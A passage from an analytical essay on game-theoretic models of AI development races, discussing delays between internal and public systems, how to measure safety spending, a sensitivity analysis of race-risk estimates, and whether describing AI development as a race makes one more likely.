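The delay between internal and public systems is easier to define. A company could tell an evaluator when it finished training a system, and the evaluator could compare that date with the release. But measuring the delay does little to help predict whether pacing would hold unless the hazard is also known. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing held with a six-month delay at a hazard of 10 percent a year but failed at 6 percent, and no existing method can tell those two hazards apart.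 The model also assumes a fixed delay that both firms know, but a company could hold a system back for longer than usual to build a secret lead.

Safety spending is hard to define. Work that stops a model from following harmful instructions may also make it more reliable for customers, so a company could count it as safety research, product development or both. If half of what labs learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, as Gan assumes, even an accurate record of chip use would leave out much of the progress.

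The estimated risk depends more on the productivity of safety research than on the share of computing power that racing labs put into capability research. If that share were a quarter, instead of the half that Gan assumes, the risk of the race would fall from 75 to 66 percent. If it were three quarters, the risk would rise to 79 percent. The risk under a common rule would stay at about 6 percent in both cases. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the risk would rise to 89 percent when racing and about 7 percent under a common rule.

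Even knowing research shares exactly would not explain why labs race. In Gan's model, a large prize that depends weakly on arriving early can produce the same speed as a smaller prize that depends strongly on it. Telling the two apart would require evidence about how much customers and investors reward the first company to reach a new capability. Past releases might provide some, though the prize for transformative AI could be quite different.

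### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some researchers object that describing AI development as a race makes a race more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han cite 2018 work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh among the writings that warn such rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible development.

Game theory partly supports this objection in coordination games. In the experiment with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who was 75 percent sure that their rival would be safe would do better by being safe too. If talk of a race reduced that confidence to 60 percent, the same player would do better by being unsafe, even though the technology had not changed. The American response to Khrushchev's boasts about missiles suggests that governments can make this kind of mistake.

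The experiments provide little direct evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han told every participant about a technological race, so they could not test whether a different description would have made people more careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* gave Qwen the same game in eight stories. Qwen never played unsafely in the standard technology story, but did so up to a third of the time in others. Since Qwen could not reliably follow the state of the game, this difference may show only that its answers depend on wording.

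The usual reply, that the incentives exist whether or not anyone describes them, is convincing where unsafe work is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does, because different vocabulary would not change that choice. It is less convincing where both racing and restraint are stable, because expectations then help decide which one occurs. But a race model, unlike the slogan that a race is inevitable, can also correct expectations. A developer can learn from it that its rival would prefer to slow down too, and what each would need to see before doing so.
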